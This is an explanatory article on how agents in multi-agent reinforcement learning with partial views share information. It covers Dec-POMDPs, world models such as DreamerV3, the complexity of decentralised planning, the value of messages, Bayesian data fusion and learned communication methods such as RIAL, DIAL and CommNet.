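# Collective world models: how agents with partial views learn to pool what they see

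## Agents that each see part of a world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that observe, act and receive a numerical reward) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually sees only part of that environment, but agents can make up for this by sending one another messages. Recent work connects those messages to world models, which are learned models that predict what an agent will observe and what reward it will get after a given action.

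CatchApple, a task from *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026), is small enough to reason about by hand. One agent stands still and watches an object fall through a grid eight columns wide. The other moves a catcher left and right along the ground. It knows its own column but sees the object's column only after the catch has succeeded or failed, so the two agents can do better than chance only if the first sends the second a message.

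### The decision problem

The usual formal description of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple. With agent indices as superscripts it reads

$$\langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, T, R, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

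- $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of agents, $n$ of them.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, with a distribution $b_0$ over starting states. In the example a state holds the object's position and direction and the catcher's column.
- $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$.
- $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ from $s$ after the joint action.
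- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive.
- $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o} = (o^1, \dots, o^n)$ on arriving in $s'$.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now.

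Amato also includes a horizon, the number of steps until the episode ends, though most work needs only the horizon or the discount.

At every step all the agents act at once, the environment moves according to $T$, each agent gets its own observation, and the team gets its reward. The agents aim to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. The problem is decentralised because each agent $i$ chooses its actions with a policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$ that depends only on $\tau^i$, its own history of actions and observations, and not on the state or on anything a teammate saw. Finding an exactly optimal set of such policies is far harder than planning for a single agent.

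A partially observable Markov game has the same parts as a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent has its own reward function $R^i$. (Amato uses the older name, partially observable stochastic game, and treats the Dec-POMDP as the case where all the rewards are the same.) CatchApple is a game in this sense. The catcher earns a point for each catch and the watcher never earns anything, so the watcher's reward gives it no signal about which messages help. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) defines its Dec-POMDP without a reward function, and its agents learn to act by copying expert demonstrations.

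### Belief, and why one look is not enough

The watcher sees where the object is, but that isn't enough to predict where it will land. Some objects in CatchApple fall straight down, while others drift one column left or right for every two rows they fall. An object in column 4 with four rows to go could therefore land in column 2, 4 or 6. A watcher that remembers seeing the object in column 3 two rows earlier can work out that it will land in column 6.

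Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that when two states look identical to an agent, a policy that reads only the current observation must treat them alike, even if the best actions differ. Knowing the best action for every state wouldn't help, because the agent can't tell which state it is in. Amato calls such policies reactive and warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do fine where the history adds little.

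Histories grow with every step, so agents need a summary. The ideal summary is the belief, a probability distribution over the states the environment might be in, given what the agent has seen and been told. For a single agent Bayes' rule updates it after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum uses the dynamics to predict the next state from the old belief, and the factor in front reweights each candidate state by how probable the new observation is in that state. Suppose the three directions of fall are equally likely, so that after one sighting in column 3 the watcher gives each a probability of one third. A sighting in column 4 two rows later has probability 1 if the object drifts right and 0 otherwise, so the watcher is now certain that it drifts right.

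The calculation is harder in a team, because the dynamics depend on every agent's actions and agent $i$ sees only its own. Amato points out that if the teammates' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose hidden state is the environment's state plus the histories of all the other agents. So a complete belief would also cover what the teammates have seen.

Memory, by contrast, does not help the catcher, because nothing in its own history indicates where the current object will land. Its belief stays spread over the columns until another agent sends it a message. Memory and messages therefore provide different missing information, and a good message may depend on the sender's memory, as the watcher's does.

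### Teammates who are still learning

Most reinforcement learning methods assume a stationary environment, one in which the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of outcomes today and next week. Learning teammates break this. From agent $i$'s side, the chance of reaching $s'$ is an average over what the others do:

$$P^i_k(s' \mid s, a^i, \tau^{-i}) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi^{-i}_k(a^{-i} \mid \tau^{-i})\; T(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

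Here $-i$ means all agents except $i$, and $k$ counts training updates. The true dynamics $T$ never change, but the teammates' policies $\pi^{-i}_k$ change at every update, so $P^i_k$ changes too, which is called non-stationarity.

In a simple example, two agents each choose a left or right door and earn 1 if both go left. Early in training, one agent's partner goes left 20% of the time, so going left has an expected reward of 0.2. Later the partner goes left 90% of the time, and the same action has an expected reward of 0.9, although the building has not changed. An agent that averages over all its experience gets an estimate that was correct only at some point in between.

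*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reports that this is known as the "moving target problem", and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how agents can end up adapting to one another in an endless cycle. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Amato notes that independent Q-learning, where each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the other agents, may fail to converge and yet can perform well. He also notes that accurate values are not enough for agents to coordinate, because if both-left and both-right earn the same reward, each agent rates its two doors equally and the pair can still choose different doors.

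The meaning of messages can also change during training. A symbol that the watcher now sends for "far right" may mean something else after another thousand updates, and a catcher that learned the old meaning will then go to the wrong place.

### The recurrent state-space model

An agent that observes images can't run Bayes' rule over all the states of its environment, because it doesn't know $T$ or $O$ and there are too many states to list. A world model learns a substitute for this calculation from experience. Most of the work on linked models builds on the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). The RSSM keeps a compact latent state in two parts, a deterministic memory $h$ and a random part $z$.

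The 2018 paper explains the split between deterministic and random state. With only a deterministic state, the model can't represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random state makes it hard to retain information, because the information has to pass through a new random draw at every step. In theory the model could learn to set the noise to zero for whatever it needs to keep, but training may never find that solution.

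The best-known current version is DreamerV3. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 150 single-agent tasks with one configuration. Written for agent $i$, a time step goes like this.

1. The recurrent update carries the memory forward from the previous step: $h^i_t = f(h^i_{t-1}, z^i_{t-1}, a^i_{t-1})$.
2. The prior guesses the random part from memory alone, before the agent looks: $\hat z^i_t \sim p(z^i_t \mid h^i_t)$.
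3. The posterior infers it again with the new observation in hand: $z^i_t \sim q(z^i_t \mid h^i_t, o^i_t)$.
4. Three predictors read the pair $(h^i_t, z^i_t)$ and output a reconstructed observation $\hat o^i_t$, a reward $\hat r^i_t$, and a continuation flag $\hat c^i_t$, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends.

The watcher's prior predicts roughly where the object should be now from where it was and how it has been moving, and the posterior corrects this prediction using the actual sighting. When the object briefly passes out of sight, the memory still holds its path.

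The survey *World Models* (2026) treats the posterior as the agent's belief about the current latent state, which is right, with some caveats. The posterior is a distribution over the model's own latent codes, which may not correspond to the environment's true states. The memory $h$ comes from one sampled sequence of past $z$ values, so the posterior doesn't carry all the uncertainty about the past. The posterior also can only contain what reached the agent, so even a perfectly trained RSSM inside the catcher would have no information about where the object is going.

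### The loss

Training has to make the predictions accurate and the prior close to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_{x} q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expected $p$ when the outcomes follow $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions match. If the watcher's prior $p$ gives each of the three directions a third, and a blurry new observation moves the posterior $q$ to 0.90 for "right" and 0.05 for each of the others, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 2.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.15 \approx 0.70$ nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). An observation that leaves no doubt gives $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. The order of $q$ and $p$ matters, because swapping them in the blurry case gives 0.93 nats.

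DreamerV3 minimises a weighted sum over each training sequence:

$$\mathcal{L}^i = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_{t} \left( 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} \right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o^i_t \mid h^i_t, z^i_t) - \ln p(r^i_t \mid h^i_t, z^i_t) - \ln p(c^i_t \mid h^i_t, z^i_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\right)$$

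Here $q$ and $p$ are the posterior and the prior at step $t$, and sg is the stop-gradient operator, which makes the optimiser treat its argument as a constant. The dynamics loss therefore trains the prior to predict the posterior. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, trains the posterior towards codes that are easy to predict. The floor of 1 nat discourages the model from making the latent state predictable by removing its information. Below the floor, the KL terms have no gradient, so training concentrates on the predictions. Both KL terms cover the whole latent state, so the 0.70 nats for a single variable only indicates the scale.

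DreamerV3's loss is a practical substitute for the variational free energy, and would equal it without the weights and the floor. The free energy is prediction error plus the gap between inferred and predicted latent states. Its negative is the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-probability the model gives to the data. Papers that add messages to an RSSM mostly add more terms of the same kind to the loss.

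One experiment in the DreamerV3 paper is directly relevant to messages. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped the gradients from reward and value prediction from shaping the latent state in some runs, and did the same with the gradients from reconstructing observations in others. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. The tasks were single-agent, so the result proves nothing about teams, but it does make it plausible that an agent can learn a useful code by predicting what it sees, even if, like the watcher, it never gets a reward.

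### Imagination

The 2018 model had no policy network. At every step, the agent used its RSSM to search for a good action sequence and took only the first action. Dreamer instead uses the model to train a policy, through a procedure called imagination that doesn't run the real environment. Imagination starts from a latent state inferred from a stored real episode. At each step, the policy picks an action, the recurrent update advances $h$, and the prior supplies $z$, because there is no observation to infer it from. The predictors supply the reward and the continuation flag. After 15 steps, a second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. The policy then shifts towards actions that did better than the critic predicted.

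The saving can be calculated from the settings in the preprint of the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Each training update replays 16 sequences of 64 real steps, or 1,024 steps, and the agent imagines 15 steps from each step, for a total of 15,360. In Minecraft the agent makes one update for every 32 real steps it collects, so the policy practises on 480 imagined steps for each real one. On BSuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks where real steps are scarcer, it practises on 15,360 for each real one.

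A world model can reduce the amount of data an agent needs. On DMLab, a suite of 30 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer with 100 million frames beat two established agents that had a billion. Hafner's team acknowledges that neither rival was designed for data efficiency, so the tenfold gap somewhat overstates Dreamer's advantage. Dreamer also needs more computation. Their implementation of PPO, a standard method without a world model, ran about ten times faster than Dreamer at its lowest level of replay.

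Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), replaces the recurrent network with transformers but still trains its policy in imagination as the final step.

To predict the results of its own action, an agent's model must also predict what its teammates will do. But a model trained on episodes from a replay buffer learns how the teammates behaved when those episodes were recorded, so non-stationarity is again a problem if their policies have since changed.

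### Who learns from what

In emergent communication, agents learn the code they use to signal. A designer could instead give the watcher a fixed code, such as the number of the landing column. When the code is emergent, the watcher starts with a few meaningless symbols, which acquire meaning through training. One answer to the question of what that training should reward is collective predictive coding (CPC), which treats the message as a hidden variable that the whole group infers together.

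In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm can use information or gradients from all the agents, and even the true state if a simulator provides it, but each agent acts on its own after training. Amato calls it the most common arrangement. It removes much of the difficulty caused by non-stationarity, since a learner that sees what its teammates did need not mistake changes in their behaviour for changes in the environment. In decentralised training with decentralised execution (DTDE), each agent learns only from its own data and the messages it receives. Takayama and colleagues enforce this with a stop-gradient on every incoming message, so the catcher's errors never adjust the watcher's parameters. Agents that must learn in the field, with no shared training phase beforehand, can only use DTDE.

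Both labels leave open whether agents exchange messages while they act. Amato's strict definition of CTDE lets an agent use only its own information while acting, yet many well-known communication methods are called CTDE even though their agents exchange messages throughout. So it helps to check separately what a system's agents exchange during training and what they exchange afterwards.

The phrase "collective world model" has two meanings in the literature. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, use it for human language. They hypothesize that people encode their separate experience of the world in a shared language, and that a large language model trained on the text recovers an approximation of what they jointly know. Nomura and colleagues use it for a system that engineers can build, in which messages link several agents' world models so that together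 they represent more of the environment than any one agent sees. Their meaning applies from here on. In the falling-object task, the watcher's model can be confident about the landing column while the catcher's model gives every column about the same probability. The link works if the catcher's model becomes more confident before the object lands.

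## Working out what has to be shared

Before choosing a way to learn messages, a builder needs to know whether messages could help and roughly how many bits they would need to carry. Both depend on how much of the state each agent sees. Older work on team planning resolves much of this.

### Who can see what

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, sort team problems by what the observations reveal. Under individual observability, each agent can tell the state from its own current observation. Under collective observability, the agents' current observations together always determine the state, even if no single agent can work it out. Collective partial observability is the general case, with no such guarantee, so the team may have to pool its histories. Observer, another task from Takayama and colleagues, is collectively observable because one agent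 sees which of 16 cells holds a reward and the other sees its own position. CatchApple isn't collectively observable, because the object sometimes passes out of sight and one sighting doesn't reveal its direction.

Agents can pool their full histories and still not know the whole state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates, so together they know the state. If the state also included terrain that neither robot could sense, they couldn't learn about it by exchanging messages.

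Collective observability is fairly easy to check in a simulator by logging the true state next to the agents' observations and looking for a joint observation that occurs in two different states. One such case rules it out, but a short log without one is only weak evidence that it holds. The state may contain details that don't affect anyone's best action, so a team can fail the test and still have no use for messages.

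Pynadath and Tambe prove that messages make no difference to the best achievable reward when every agent sees the state. The proof applies to optimal policies that all the agents know. Agents that are still learning can fail to coordinate even when they see everything, for example by walking through different doors when they need to use the same one.

Agents can sometimes communicate without a message channel. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that if one robot's observations depend on what a second robot does, the second can signal by moving. For example, the robots might agree to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at a certain spot, and at another place otherwise.

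### How hard it is to plan without messages

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, measured how hard it is to find the best policies for a limited number of steps. They compare three complexity classes. A computer can solve problems in P in time polynomial in their size. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take far longer to solve. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one may take even longer. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

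Planning for one agent that sees the state is P-complete, and for one agent with partial observations it is PSPACE-complete. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, even when the agents' joint observations always fix the state. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem. (Bernstein and colleagues assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. Longer horizons can't make the general problem easier.)

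The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a team task. The puzzle is to cover a huge board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment gives each of two agents one location on the board, bit by bit, and each agent must name the tile that belongs there. Neither agent knows the other's location, and the rewards penalise answers that don't fit together. The agents can avoid an expected loss only if they both answer from the same valid tiling, so finding good policies means solving the puzzle.

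Part of the difficulty is the number of policies. A policy needs an action for every possible history. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent that acts five times, once after each observation, has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories, and therefore $2^{62}$ policies, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. A single controller also has an enormous number of policies, but it can compress each history into a belief and plan backwards from the last step. Teammates can't do this separately, because each one's best action depends on what the others will do after histories it hasn't seen.

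Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the answer changes with the price of messages:

| | Each agent sees the state | Current observations together fix the state | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages at a price | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

When each message reduces the team's reward, allowing messages doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case, because the penalty may be so large that the best team never sends one. If the agents observe nothing, the problem is NP-complete regardless of the penalty, because they have nothing to tell one another.

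These are worst cases, and a particular task may be much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the difficulty drops from NEXP to NP when joint observations determine the state and neither agent's moves or observations affect the other's, as with the two robots. Each robot then needs only its current position and the time to choose its action. But they also cite a proof that even approximating the best joint policy stays in NEXP in general, so learning methods that settle for nearly optimal policies still face the problem and come without a guarantee. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which can itself be enormous.

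### What free messages buy

The bottom row of the table rests on a proof by Pynadath and Tambe. If messages are free, instant and noiseless, and each agent can send its whole observation, no team can do better than one whose members send everything at every step. An agent that has received everything can work out which messages its teammates would have sent under any other scheme, and act as it would have acted then. The team becomes a single controller that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions, so its problem is an ordinary single-agent one.

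Full sharing assumes a channel without delays, noise or limits on capacity, but real channels have all three. It also assumes that every agent interprets every message correctly from the start, which isn't true when agents have to learn the code. So for a learned system, the reward with full sharing is an upper limit that training may not reach.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove a related result for the case where every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount. If the agents' joint observations determine the state, no language does better than sending observations, and an agent only ever needs to send its latest one. This fails when long messages reduce the reward more than short ones. A robot might then do better to send one coordinate, or just its distance from a landmark. It also fails when the team needs its histories. Agents that exchange every observation at every step can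 remember them all, but an agent that communicates only occasionally has to send a summary of what it remembers. For this reason, Takayama and colleagues generate messages from the world model's latent state.

### A prize on a grid

A prize lies in one cell of a four-by-four grid, with every cell equally likely. Agent A sees the prize's row and agent B sees its column. The team earns 1 if both agents name the right cell, and 0 otherwise. Each agent has to learn which of four rows or columns the other sees, which takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If each agent sends the other two bits, the team can always win.

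With fewer bits, the result depends on whether the agents have agreed on a rule. If they send nothing and guess at random, A names the right column 1/4 of the time and B names the right row 1/4 of the time, so they succeed 1/16 of the time. Now suppose they agree beforehand to assume that the prize is on the diagonal. When the prize is in row 3, A names column 3, and when it is in column 3, B names row 3. They now succeed on four of the sixteen cells, or 1/4 of the time, because each agent is right as often as before but both are right on the same occasions.

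A uses one bit to tell B whether the row is in the top or bottom half, and B uses one bit to tell A whether the column is in the left or right half. This leaves a two-by-two block. If both agents guess at random, they win 1/4 of the time. If they agree to assume the cell is on a particular diagonal, they win 1/2 of the time.

No scheme does better than the agreed rule. If B sends $v$ bits, A can choose between at most $2^v$ columns for any given row, so A is right at most $2^v/4$ of the time. The same goes for B if A sends $u$ bits. With up to two bits each, the best possible success rate is therefore

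$$P(\text{success}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2^{\min(u,v)}$$

So one-way messages don't help here. If A sends its full row and B sends nothing, B knows the exact cell but A still doesn't know the column, so the team wins 1/4 of the time, the same as with no messages.

Now let each bit cost $\kappa$, in the same units as the reward.

| Bits sent by each agent | Success with random guesses | Success with an agreed rule | Net reward with an agreed rule |
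|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | $1/4$ |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | $1/2 - 2\kappa$ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $1 - 4\kappa$ |

Sending two bits each beats silence when $4\kappa < 3/4$, that is, when the penalty per bit $\kappa$ is below 3/16. Sending one bit each is never the best choice, because it beats silence only when the penalty is below 1/8, and two bits each beat one bit each whenever it is below 1/4. If the comparison is with agents that guess at random, two bits each appear worthwhile up to a penalty of 15/64, which is too high. Measurements of the value of messages should therefore use as a baseline a silent team that had a fair chance to learn its own rule.

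These thresholds apply when the agents fix the number of bits beforehand. In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, an agent can also send nothing, which doesn't reduce the reward, and silence can carry meaning. Suppose A stays silent for rows 1 and 2, sends a 0 for row 3 and a 1 for row 4, and B does the same with columns. Together they send one bit on average and win 5/8 of the time, which beats permanent silence if each bit reduces the reward by less than 3/8. Codes that also use the timing of messages can do better.

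In longer tasks, the value of a message depends on what would go wrong without it. Pynadath and Tambe analysed STEAM, a teamwork program in which an agent that sees the team reach its goal announces it only if $\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$. Here $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of their carrying on and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and $C_{mt}$ is 10, the agent sends the message when $C_c$ is below 3. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of domains. Their own test compares all the possible futures with and without the announcement, so its running time grows exponentially with the horizon.

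### An imaginary coordinator

The diagonal rule is an example of a more general method. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator that knows only the information all the agents share. Because it doesn't see any agent's private information, it gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps private information to an action, instead of choosing the actions itself. In the silent grid game, the coordinator knows nothing about the prize. Under one optimal pair of prescriptions, A names the column with the same number as its row, and B names the row with the same number as its column. The coordinator's choices depend only on shared information, so every agent can work them out for itself, and nobody has to play the coordinator in practice.

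In a small example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents see the same shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. A direct search must try $2^4 \times 2^4 = 256$ pairs of strategies. The coordinator can search separately for each of the shared bit's two values, with 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it tries only 32 pairs.

Over many steps, the coordinator faces a single-agent problem with partial observations. Write $C_t$ for the common information at step $t$, and $\ell^i_t$ for what only agent $i$ has, which is its current observation and whatever it remembers but hasn't shared. The coordinator's belief is

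$$\Pi_t(s, \ell^1, \dots, \ell^n) = P(s_t = s,\ \ell^1_t = \ell^1, \dots, \ell^n_t = \ell^n \mid C_t)$$

and some optimal team has policies of the form $a^i_t = g^i_t(\ell^i_t, \Pi_t)$. An agent can therefore replace the whole common history with one belief, which covers the state and also what each teammate might privately know. The result also applies when agents share information late or only every few steps.

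This reformulation is exact, so the worst case of Bernstein and colleagues still applies. The difficulty is now the number of prescriptions, which grows exponentially with the amount of private information. In the silent grid game, A needs to pick a column for each of four rows, so it has $4^4 = 256$ possible rules, and the two agents have 65,536 possible pairs of rules. After each agent sends one bit, 16 pairs remain for each combination of messages. After two bits each, one pair remains. Messages therefore make the planning problem smaller as well as helping the agents find the prize.

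### Combining noisy readings

In the grid game, A and B each see different things without error. More often, agents get noisy readings of the same thing. Suppose A measures an object's position as 10 with an error variance of 4, and B measures it as 13 with an error variance of 1. Precision is one divided by the variance, so A's reading has precision $\lambda^A = 0.25$ and B's has precision $\lambda^B = 1$.

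If the errors are independent and Gaussian, and the agents knew nothing beforehand, the combined belief is proportional to the product of the two bell curves. The logarithm of each curve is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(x-\mu)^2$ plus a constant, where $\mu$ is the reading. Multiplying the curves adds the logarithms, and collecting the terms in $x^2$ and $x$ gives

$$\lambda = \lambda^A + \lambda^B, \qquad \mu = \frac{\lambda^A \mu^A + \lambda^B \mu^B}{\lambda^A + \lambda^B}$$

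The combined precision is 1.25 and the combined estimate is $(2.5 + 13)/1.25 = 12.4$. The variance falls to 0.8, so even A's poor reading helps a little.

The agents have to send their precisions as well as their readings. If they exchanged only the readings and took the plain average, the error variance would be $(4 + 1)/4 = 1.25$, worse than if B had ignored A. Some systems that learn messages use the same multiplication, known as a product of experts, as an approximation.

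### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose A and B exchange beliefs again without taking any new readings. Both now hold an estimate of 12.4 with a precision of 1.25. If each treats the other's belief as new evidence, the precision doubles to 2.5, and it doubles again with each further exchange. After four of these repeat exchanges, they hold a precision of 20, which implies a typical error of 0.22, though their actual typical error is still 0.89. They will then largely ignore new evidence. A fresh reading of 9 with a precision of 1 should move the estimate to 10.9, but it moves theirs only to 12.2.

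With three agents, the estimate itself goes wrong. Suppose A reads 10 and B and C both read 13, each with a precision of 1. A sends its reading to B and C, so each of them holds an estimate of 11.5 with a precision of 2. If C then sends its belief to B and B adds it in, B counts A's reading twice and gets 11.5 with a precision of 4. The right answer is 12 with a precision of 3.

Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, call this rumour propagation, and the exact cure is to divide by whatever both sides already share. If $D^i$ and $D^j$ are the evidence behind two agents' beliefs,

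$$p(x \mid D^i \cup D^j) \propto \frac{p(x \mid D^i)\; p(x \mid D^j)}{p(x \mid D^i \cap D^j)}$$

For Gaussians this means subtracting the shared precision. B's and C's precisions add up to 4, and subtracting A's precision of 1 leaves 3. The estimate is $(23 + 23 - 10)/3 = 12$.

Agents can have information in common without exchanging a message. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that common information also comes from using the same model of how the state changes. In the example, A's reading could be replaced by a prior that B and C both started from, and the sums would be the same. So two agents whose world models have learned the same dynamics can double-count their shared expectations the first time they communicate.

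A learned receiver doesn't have to add precisions. If its training loss penalises confident errors, it may well learn to discount repeated evidence. But the discount would be fitted to the pattern of exchanges in training, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be right with more agents or more rounds.

To apply the exact rule, agents need to know what information they share. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes two ways to track this. One way is to attach a pedigree to every piece of information, listing where it came from, but Dagan and Ahmed consider this impractical in large, changing networks. The other way is to arrange the agents in a tree, so that information never has a second route back to its sender. Each pair of neighbours can then use a channel filter to keep a running estimate of what they have in common.

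If nobody knows what the agents share, the usual method is covariance intersection. It takes a weighted average of the two precisions where the simple rule adds them:

$$\Lambda = \omega \Lambda^i + (1-\omega) \Lambda^j, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the precision matrix, which covers several variables at once. The estimates, each multiplied by its precision, combine with the same weights. The agents choose $\omega$ to minimize the resulting uncertainty. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) shows that this fusion rule amounts to adding the two beliefs and subtracting a guess at the common part.

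Covariance intersection avoids double counting, but it discards real evidence. For a single number, it takes a weighted average of the two precisions, which can't exceed the larger one, so the best it can do is keep the more precise belief. It does more when agents know different things. Suppose A has a precision of 1 on an object's row and 0.1 on its column, and B has the reverse. If their evidence is independent, the exact combined precision is 1.1 on both. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 0.55 on both, so A becomes more certain of the column but less certain of the row it saw for itself.

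Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) get tighter results by using several weights where the problem's structure allows it (*Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*). In the example, if the designer knows that row and column errors are independent, each can have its own weight, and the pair keeps a precision of 1 on both.

Agents can also avoid sending variables the receiver doesn't need. Dagan and Ahmed describe 30 robots that help one another find their positions. With four unknown position values per robot, a full joint belief has 120 variables and a 120 by 120 covariance matrix. A robot that tracks only itself and three neighbours needs 16 variables. In their numerical examples, sending only the relevant parts cut communication by more than 99.5% in the best case. But the variables a robot leaves out may still link its errors to a neighbour's, and a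 fusion rule that ignores those links can make the robot overconfident again.

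## Choosing what trains the messages

In the prize game, the agents agreed on a code before play began. Learning agents have to develop a code through training, so a builder must decide what makes one message better than another. The builder can judge messages by reward, where a message is good if the agents earn more after it, or by prediction, where a message is good if it describes what the sender sees. This choice affects whether a code emerges at all, what it conveys, and what the agents must share while they train.

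### Sending a message as an action

The most direct way to use reward is to treat sending a message as one more action. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). Each agent has a recurrent network that reads its observation, its memory and the messages from the previous step. The network estimates a value for every action and, separately, for every message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. With 5 actions and 16 messages, the network needs 21 outputs, instead of the 80 it would need to value every pair. The agent then uses the reward to correct both estimates in the same way.

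This can stall at the start, because a message pays off only if the receiver already acts on it. Foerster and colleagues show the problem in a tiny task. Agent A sees a random bit $o^A$ and sends one bit to agent B. B sees its own random bit $o^B$ and chooses $a^B$, which is 0 or 1. The team's reward is

$$r = (-1)^{o^A + o^B + a^B}$$

so B should make the sum even, and can't do so reliably without A's bit. As long as B's choices don't depend on the message, the reward averages zero whichever message A sends. A's estimates for both messages stay at zero, and A has no reason to send different messages for different bits. B then has nothing to gain from reading them.

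### Passing errors back through the channel

Foerster and colleagues' other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), trains the sender on the receiver's errors. During training, the sender's output feeds directly into the receiver's network as a real number. When the receiver's value estimate is wrong, backpropagation, which calculates how much each number in a network contributed to an error, continues through the channel into the sender's network.

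In the tiny task, suppose that in B's untrained network, a larger $m^A$ happens to raise B's estimate a little when $o^B + a^B$ is even and lower it a little when the sum is odd. If A saw 0, even sums earn +1 and odd sums earn −1, so a larger message would have made B's estimate more accurate every time. If A saw 1, a smaller message would have. A therefore starts sending different numbers for 0 and 1, even though B is still choosing at random. RIAL can't start learning to communicate until B's actions respond to the message, whereas DIAL only needs B's estimates to respond, which they almost always do with random initial weights.

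The tasks allow only discrete messages, so after training each number becomes 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. To prepare for this, DIAL adds random noise to the message during training and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. The noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart, which pushes the sender towards extreme values that stay distinct after rounding. Foerster and colleagues estimate that once the noise has a standard deviation above 2, a receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, so the channel carries about one bit.

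In one test of both methods, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's after five steps, sending one bit per step. Four of those bits arrive in time to be useful, which is enough to encode sixteen values. DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, but RIAL's agents learned nothing. In an easier task with three agents, both methods found the best policy, and DIAL found it faster. Both usually did better when all the agents shared one network.

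Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, went further and left the messages continuous. In their system, CommNet, an agent sends its hidden state, and each receiver gets the average of everyone else's. Over several rounds $k$ within one time step, agent $i$ computes

$$h^i_{k+1} = f(h^i_k, c^i_k), \qquad c^i_{k+1} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} h^j_{k+1}$$

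where $c^i_k$ is the averaged message. Every step is differentiable, so an error in one agent's action adjusts what all the others send.

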